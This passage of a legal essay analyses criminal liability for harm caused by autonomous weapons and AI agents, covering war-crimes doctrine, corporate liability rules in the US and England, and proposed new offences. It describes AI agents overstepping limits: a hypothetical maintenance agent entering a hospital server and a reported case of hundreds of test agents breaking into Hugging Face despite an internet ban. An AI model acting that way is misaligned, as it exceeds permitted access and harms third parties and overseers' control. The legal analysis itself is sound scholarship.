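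The colonel belongs in the third row at most. Even under *Galić*, the court would have to decide whether a drone sent to destroy tanks had made an attack on civilians.

In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo (2022) uses a similar bus example to explain why this is difficult. The most likely violation with such a weapon is an indiscriminate attack, one that hits military targets and civilians without distinguishing between them. The laws of war prohibit such attacks, but neither treaty makes them a war crime in their own right. International courts have dealt with this by treating them as attacks on civilians. Bo points out that the two wrongs are quite different, because someone who attacks indiscriminately fails to aim properly rather than aiming at civilians.

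The tribunal went furthest in punishing the use of an inaccurate weapon in the case of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader. In May 1995 he ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people and wounded more than two hundred. The judges found that the rockets, fired from the edge of their range, could not hit a specific target, and convicted him of attacking civilians. The same reasoning could apply to a commander who knows that her weapon is uncontrollable. But Martić's rockets were bound to scatter over a crowded city, while the colonel's drone usually followed its instructions.

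The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's report *Retaining human responsibility in development and use of AWS* (2022) explains that whether an autonomous weapon is inherently indiscriminate depends partly on how well people can foresee its effects. The law doesn't specify how much technical knowledge they need. States also disagree about malfunctions, though their dispute is about state responsibility rather than the criminal liability of individual officers. The United States says that unintended harm from an accident does not in itself violate the laws of war, while Switzerland says that a state remains legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by its weapons' malfunctions.

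Suppose the sergeant sees the drone turning towards the bus, recognises the danger and doesn't press the abort button. Most national legal systems can treat this omission as committing the crime if he had a duty to act, and Bo thinks the duty to suspend an unlawful attack may be such a duty. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act. The Rome Statute has no general rule on liability for omissions because its drafters deleted one, and scholars disagree about the effect of the deletion.

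An earlier article by Bo, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), argues that a recklessness standard would better capture the wrong of knowingly accepting the risk of killing civilians. But it concludes that most people who work with such systems would not meet even that lower standard, because autonomy changes what they can perceive and understand. The colonel is an exception because she had read the results.

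Another proposal would treat the drone as the colonel's unwitting intermediary. Zamani attributes it to the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who would hold a person liable if she had enough control over the circumstances and foresaw the likely outcome. The Rome Statute allows a conviction for committing a crime through another, but only through another "person", a word that also poses a problem in the *Model Penal Code*. Article 30 would also still apply, so foreseeing a modest risk would not be enough.

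National military law offers a less serious charge. In the United States, for example, a soldier who negligently fails to perform her duties commits dereliction of duty. A court-martial might convict the colonel of that for ignoring the trial results. It is a lesser offence than the deaths might suggest, but it describes her fault fairly well.

### Do human mistakes leave the same gap?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller denies that any of this is a special reason to reject autonomous weapons. In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he notes that ordinary war already produces wrongful deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible. It is not a war crime when a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or when a soldier attacks a vehicle he mistakes for an enemy tank. Heller therefore thinks this gap in responsibility matters only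 if autonomous weapons make it larger, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

This is a good reply to Sparrow's argument that using such weapons is wrong because nobody can be held responsible for the deaths. It helps the colonel much less, because Heller excuses the soldier who fires the missile as long as he "did not suspect that it might malfunction", and she had more than a suspicion.

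Whether autonomous weapons widen the gap also depends on how one measures it. If soldiers unlawfully or mistakenly killed 100 civilians in a campaign, 20 of them deliberately, a court could in principle punish somebody for those 20 deaths, but nobody would be guilty of the other 80. Autonomous weapons might kill only 50, all by mistake. The number of deaths with nobody to punish would then fall from 80 to 50, but their share would rise from 80% to 100%. Heller's comparison favours the weapons if the aim is to protect civilians, but somebody who cares mainly about a victim's chance of justice could reasonably disagree.

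Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the existing accountability gap is real but does not consider it inevitable. She blames it partly on laws that focus on intended harm and partly on a lack of political will. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of how responsibility disappears in an ordinary air strike. The analyst feels that the commander pushed for a low casualty estimate, the commander believes he relied on good information, and everyone can call the result a mistake. AI adds another layer to this process.

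Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison cleanly. Statistics on human targeting errors are scarce, and a weapon's test results may not predict what it does on a different battlefield. People and AI systems also usually work together. A programmer's assumption can produce a bad recommendation, which a hurried officer then approves, so it makes little sense to classify the error as human or mechanical. Bo fears that courts will either blame the nearest operator or accept that nobody is to blame. In 2025 she knew of no war crimes prosecution over an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system that could show which is more likely.

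Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concedes that some of this is fair but defends the comparison. He argues that an army should use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if the weapon would comply with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers, and that the state that wants to use it must prove that it would. He thinks autonomous weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban combat. His rejoinder does not return to the accountability gap.

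Heller is more persuasive about whether to allow these weapons, because it would be odd to prefer more civilian deaths so that courts had more people to convict. But Bo is more persuasive about what should happen after they kill civilians. A commander who read about a fault and ignored it should not be excused just because soldiers' honest mistakes go unpunished. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and foreseeable risks, which would suit the colonel's case much better than asking whether the colonel intended to kill.

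### What the UN decided in November 2026

Governments had a chance to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, at a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This UN treaty restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. In late October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons.

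The UN arms conference did not agree to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a group of experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether they should be legally binding.

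The decision settles who will draft the rules and how long they have, but leaves open whether states will have to obey them. It doesn't change the colonel's criminal liability. States had already agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for these weapons and that commanders should operate them within a responsible chain of command, but those principles aren't binding and create no offence.

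A binding protocol could require states to create crimes in their own law, though it wouldn't amend the Rome Statute. The convention's amended protocol on landmines, adopted in 1996, already requires states to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. If the experts copy that clause, the argument about whether "wilfully" includes recklessness will start again. They could avoid it by naming recklessness in the clause, or by proposing an offence of launching a weapon known to have a serious, uncorrected tendency to attack the wrong targets. Any state could add such an offence to its own military law without waiting for 2028.

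## Can the company or its executives be convicted?

The deployer in the hospital case is a company, but its employees read the test results and removed the approval step. To convict the company, a court needs a legal rule for deciding whose acts and thoughts count as the company's.

### When an employee's crime is the company's

American federal courts apply the broadest rule, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). Under it, a company is guilty of any crime an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The US Supreme Court approved the rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), where a railway's managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers.

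A company can be convicted of a crime even if it told its employees not to commit it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), businesses in Portland, Oregon, agreed to favour suppliers who contributed to a fund for attracting conventions. Hilton's purchasing agent threatened one supplier with the loss of the hotel's business, although his manager had told him to stay out of the scheme. An appeal court still upheld the company's conviction. The purchasing agent had exceeded his instructions much as AI agents do.

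In the hospital case, the manager who removed the approval step was doing her job and saving the company time, so she meets both conditions. But the company is liable for her conduct only if she also committed a crime. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, argues that respondeat superior has nothing to attribute to the company when an algorithm misbehaves without human misconduct. He contrasts this with a case in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed to fix prices and programmed software to match them automatically, which gave prosecutors a human crime to charge.

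The hospital case falls between the two. Somebody at the deployer behaved badly by removing a safeguard despite the test results. But that decision isn't hacking, and it is homicide only if the person was reckless or grossly negligent about a death.

States prosecute most homicides, and their rules for convicting companies can be narrower than federal ones. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a company is guilty of most serious offences only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated them, so a junior engineer's recklessness wouldn't be enough.

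Prosecutors have tried to convict a manufacturer of homicide for a product it knew to be dangerous. In 1980 Ford stood trial in Indiana for reckless homicide after three teenagers burned to death in a Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was prone to rupture in rear-end collisions. Ford had announced a recall two months before the crash and argued that it had done everything it could to get the cars back. The jury acquitted Ford. A developer that was already repairing its agent could make a similar argument, but the deployer in the hospital case had made its agent less safe.

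The relevant knowledge may also be spread across several employees. Suppose one employee read the test results, another removed the approval step, and a third knew that the client's network connected to a hospital. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. Diamantis notes that few courts elsewhere have adopted this rule.

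Adding up what different people knew would be useful against OpenAI, where one team had seen the agents' message board in May and other staff made the decisions in June and July. A senator's letter to the company (Capitol Releases, 2026) cites a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". But combining their knowledge doesn't prove recklessness, which requires that somebody recognised the danger and went ahead anyway.

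### Senior managers in England

The English test for convicting a company used to be much narrower. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a prosecutor generally had to show that the company's "directing mind and will", in practice a member of the board, had committed the crime.

This made large companies very hard to convict. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and managers had dismissed captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. The manslaughter case against the ferry company failed because prosecutors couldn't prove that any one sufficiently senior person was guilty.

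Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced the old test on June 29, 2026. As Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains, an organisation now commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. An equivalent rule had applied to economic crimes since December 2023, but prosecutors had not brought a case under it by July 2026.

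The new rule is harsher than the American one in that the company needn't have stood to gain from the crime, so a finance director who steals from his employer could make the employer guilty of fraud. As under respondeat superior, a good compliance programme is no defence, although prosecutors may take it into account when deciding whether to charge. Unlike the new rule, the American rule also covers junior staff.

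An operations director who removed the approval step for all the deployer's clients would probably count as a senior manager. But under section 250, the company is guilty only if she has committed an offence herself. She didn't know that the agent would enter the hospital's server, which rules out most hacking charges, and the risk of death probably wasn't obvious enough for manslaughter. If she later read the logs and let the agent continue, the company could also be guilty of any offence she then committed.

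### A badly run company

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 suits the hospital case better. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. The way senior management ran those activities must be a substantial element in the breach.

Prosecutors can combine several failures, such as ignoring the test results, removing the approval step and never blocking the agent's connections to other systems, without proving that any one manager is personally guilty. Conviction under the Act still depends on how senior managers ran the business, but the jury assesses their conduct as a whole. It may also consider whether the company's attitudes or accepted practices encouraged breaches of health and safety law.

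The first conviction came in 2011, against Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, after an unsupported trial pit collapsed and killed a young geologist. The company was tiny, with one director who ran almost everything. A large AI developer would be harder to convict because its lawyers could argue that a few engineers had ignored sound policies.

In the hospital case, a judge would first have to decide whether the deployer owed a duty of care to a patient it didn't know about. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the breach was gross and caused the death. Unlike the law for individuals, the Act doesn't separately require an obvious risk of death, but a jury would probably struggle to call the breach gross if nobody could have seen a danger to life.

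The Act also abolished the ordinary offence of gross negligence manslaughter for companies, so a court would have to decide whether section 250 of the 2026 law lets prosecutors attribute that offence to a company again when a senior manager commits it.

### If the agent were an employee

Johnson quotes Paul Ohm's suggestion of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack. The substitution is so damaging because of cases like *Hilton Hotels*. If 700 employees had broken into another company to do better in a test set by OpenAI, a prosecutor could argue that they were doing their jobs and trying to benefit their employer. OpenAI's ban on internet access would have been no better a defence than the hotel manager's instructions.

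The same exercise would prove less in England, because the company wouldn't automatically be guilty of crimes committed by 700 junior employees. In either country, each replacement also changes the facts by adding a person who could have a guilty mind.

A prosecutor can learn more from the parts of those reports that describe people's decisions. On-call staff advised on June 27 that the evaluation didn't have to stop, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. A court could judge those decisions without treating software as a person, though the passages describing them don't read like a confession to hacking.

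Diamantis wants the law to make a substitution similar to Ohm's. He argues that a company acts through an algorithm, as it does through its staff, provided it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. Control includes the power to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he proposes that such a company should be liable "just as if the algorithm were a human employee". Otherwise, he warns, companies can reduce their liability by replacing people with software.

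The deployer in the hospital case could override the agent and switch it off, and it profited from the agent's work. Under Diamantis's test, the break-in would be the deployer's own act. The developer might also be liable, since it designed the agent and can modify it. Diamantis accepts that working out who controls an algorithm would be expensive, but thinks companies would evade a simpler rule.

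In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Darryl Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, gives three reasons for preferring a new offence.

His first objection is that respondeat superior attributes the crime to the company however good its safeguards were. I think this is a serious problem when the doctrine is applied to AI agents. If every incident included all the elements of a crime, a company running a million tasks at the tested rate would be guilty of about 30 crimes, even if nobody could have made the agent safer. Prosecutors might decline to charge it, but a careful company shouldn't have to depend on that.

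The second is that an AI system has no state of mind to attribute to the company. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* raises a related difficulty in civil law, where respondeat superior applies only if the employee has committed a wrong. Diamantis anticipated the problem in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), which proposes sometimes treating companies as knowing what is on their servers and intending what their automated systems decide. He would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

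Slabe replies that such patterns may be difficult and expensive to prove. That seems right for the hospital case, where a single break-in is weak evidence of intention and a rate of 3 in 100,000 looks more like a rare failure. The reply is less persuasive for the Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents and left extensive records. OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about the agents' motive, but a court wouldn't need to settle that to conclude that the agents meant to get in. It is harder to say whether a company deserves conviction for an intention that none of its people shared.

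Slabe's third reason is that an offence based on harm would spare prosecutors from fitting an agent's behaviour to the elements of an existing crime. This is convenient, but those elements also separate criminal harm from lawful harm. An agent that finds a cheaper supplier may ruin the old one, and one that publishes an accurate safety report may make a company's share price collapse. A new offence would have to specify the kinds of harm it covers, such as death, injury or damage to computers, or it would punish companies for things that people may lawfully do.

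As a compromise, Weigend accepts Diamantis's requirements of control and benefit, but would punish a company only if it was also at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising the system. He thinks it is fair to hold a company liable if a robot had a "recognizable propensity to cause harm", a description that fits the maintenance agent well.

### The president and the rats

None of these rules puts an executive in prison. The responsible corporate officer doctrine, a civilian doctrine similar to command responsibility, is the American doctrine most likely to do so. It can make executives guilty because they had the authority to prevent a violation and didn't.

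The responsible corporate officer doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that repackaged drugs and sold them under its own label, and some of the drugs were mislabelled or too weak. He had no personal part in the shipments, but the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It held that the food and drug law applies to everyone with a "responsible share" in the prohibited transaction, whether or not they knew of any wrongdoing.

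In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the following year. Park said that he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The Court upheld the conviction partly because the trouble in Philadelphia had warned him that he couldn't rely on them.

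An executive can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Park's case requires him to produce some evidence of this, after which the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power. The defense might succeed for an executive whose board overruled her when she tried to stop an AI agent's release, but it would not succeed for one who could have stopped the release by sending an email.

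*United States v. DeCoster* (2016) showed that the punishment can include prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. Tests had found salmonella in the company's hens and barns before the outbreak, but it kept selling eggs from those hens without testing them. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and prosecutors accepted that they hadn't known the particular eggs were contaminated. An appeal court upheld a three-month prison sentence for each. One judge in the majority stressed that the men had been negligent, and one judge dissented.

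The DeCosters' position was close to that of an AI executive with worrying test results. If the doctrine applied to AI agents, OpenAI's leaders could hardly defend themselves by saying that they hadn't heard of the agents' message board in July. Their liability would depend on whether they had the authority to prevent what happened.

But the doctrine applies only to certain regulatory offences, mainly those protecting the public from dangerous food, drugs and pollution. A prosecutor can't use it to convict an executive of hacking or manslaughter. The new state laws on advanced AI don't create an offence to which it could apply either, because their penalties are civil.

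It may still reach some AI executives. An agent that adjusts ventilators could count as a medical device, and selling an adulterated or misbranded device is a crime under the same law under which Dotterweich and Park were convicted. The Clean Water Act's criminal penalties cover "any responsible corporate officer", so they might apply to an executive whose agent ran a chemical plant and negligently polluted a river. Neither law covers the maintenance agent, because it restores backups and doesn't treat patients or control a plant.

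England has a narrower equivalent in health and safety law. If a company breaks the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 with a director's consent or connivance, or because of the director's neglect, the director is guilty too and can go to prison for up to two years. Unlike in *Park*, prosecutors must prove consent, connivance or neglect in addition to the director's position.

### Failing to prevent harm

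Under a failure-to-prevent offence, a company is guilty of letting someone else's crime happen, so the court doesn't have to decide whose crimes count as the company's. Britain introduced its first such offence, for bribery, in 2010 and has since added offences for tax evasion and fraud.

The fraud offence in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 took effect on September 1, 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent, subsidiary or anyone else providing services on its behalf commits fraud to benefit it or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

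Section 199 doesn't apply when an AI agent commits the apparent fraud, because the offence requires a fraud by an associated person. In the Law Commission's example of the agent that writes false statements to investors, no associated person has committed one. Slabe wants to remove that requirement.

| | Section 199 | Slabe's proposed offence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the harmful act | A person associated with the organisation | An AI system |
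| What the act must be | Fraud intended to benefit the organisation or its clients | Conduct that causes harm above a threshold fixed by statute |
| Who can be guilty | A large organisation | A company that developed and deployed the system |
| What the company must prove to avoid conviction | Reasonable procedures, or that none were reasonable to expect | Reasonable precautions and due diligence |

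Under Slabe's proposal, the prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that the agent or anyone at the company knew or intended anything. Using a system internally would count as deploying it, so tests like OpenAI's would be covered. He describes the result as a negligence offence in which the company has to prove its innocence. By contrast, the AI Agent Accountability Act would apparently require prosecutors to prove that a developer's precautions were inadequate.

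His wording requires the defendant to have "developed and deployed" the system. In the hospital case, the developer did both, because releasing an agent publicly counts as deployment. But the deployer bought the agent from another company, so it would escape liability even though it removed the approval step. Changing "and" to "or" would fix this, and a court could then ask each company about the precautions within its control.

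Another drawback is that the conviction would be less specific about the wrong. "Failing to prevent harm" could describe a careless software update or a disaster that killed hundreds, so the statute would need to grade its penalties by the seriousness of the harm and perhaps of the fault.

Slabe considers the simpler option of convicting companies regardless of their precautions. Senator Josh Hawley stated the principle at September's Senate hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). That may be a good rule for compensation, but Slabe would keep the defence in criminal law because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. He also points out that civil claims depend on victims who are willing to sue. Hugging Face formed a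 partnership with OpenAI instead of suing.

### What Britain and Italy have enacted

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed company responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. Prosecutors can charge the company with misleading regulators about safety, but they can't charge it merely because its car injured somebody, as Slabe's proposal would allow. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so British drivers can't yet rely on the Act's immunity.

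Italy's more general AI law, Law 132/2025, in force since October 10, 2025, allows a heavier sentence when somebody uses AI as an insidious means of committing a crime, or in a way that hinders the victim's defence or makes the consequences worse. It also created an offence of spreading harmful deepfakes. Both provisions are written for crimes committed by a human being, so neither would apply to the deployer.

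The same law instructed the government to write a much more relevant offence by decree within twelve months. The offence would cover people who intentionally or negligently fail to adopt or update safety measures when making, distributing or professionally using AI, if this puts life, public safety or national security in concrete danger. It wouldn't require a death, and "professional use" would cover a deployer that bought its agent. Italian prosecutors can't charge this offence until a decree containing it is in force.

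### Fines and reversed burdens

A company can't go to prison, and critics whom Weigend cites object that fining it hurts shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. The fines can also be too small to matter. Ford faced a maximum of $30,000 over the three deaths in the Pinto.

Slabe replies that a conviction damages the careers of a company's officers, and that a court can put a company on probation and order reforms. But probation did not stop the Californian utility PG&E from offending again. In 2016 a federal jury convicted it of safety offences after a gas pipeline exploded and killed eight people, and the judge later put it on probation for five years. During the probation, one of its power lines started the Camp Fire. PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a fine of about $3.5 million. No executive faced charges over those deaths.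 When the probation ended, the supervising judge called PG&E "a continuing menace to California".

That is a reason to strengthen court orders and charge individuals as well, more than a reason to give up on corporate convictions. A court that could stop a developer from releasing a model, or require an approval step that nobody can switch off, would affect safety more directly than a fine. If nobody can prove which manager was at fault, convicting the company may also be fairer than blaming the engineer who happened to be on duty.

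The objection to reversing the burden of proof is stronger. Under the ordinary rule, a jury must acquit a company even if it is fairly sure that the company's precautions were unreasonable. Under Slabe's proposal, it would have to convict even if it thought the precautions were just as likely to have been reasonable as not. He says a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about", but jurors who have just heard how a patient died may find it hard to accept that any precautions were reasonable.

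The best reason for reversing the burden of proof is that the company holds most of the evidence. It knows what it tested, what it found and why it removed a safeguard. The change would also give developers less reason to avoid testing, because a developer that never tested its agent would find it very hard to prove that it took reasonable precautions.

Courts have accepted similar rules. In *R v Davies* (2002), the English Court of Appeal upheld a health and safety law that requires employers to prove they did everything reasonably practicable. The court thought this fair partly because employers choose to run a business and know what precautions they took, and partly because the offence then carried no prison sentence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to make a defendant prove a defence to murder, as long as the prosecutor still proved every element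 of the crime.

The reasoning in *Davies* supports making a large AI company prove that its precautions were adequate. It gives much less support for placing that burden on an executive who could go to prison. The rule in *Park* would be fairer to her. Once she produced evidence that she couldn't have prevented the harm, the prosecutor would have to prove that she could have.
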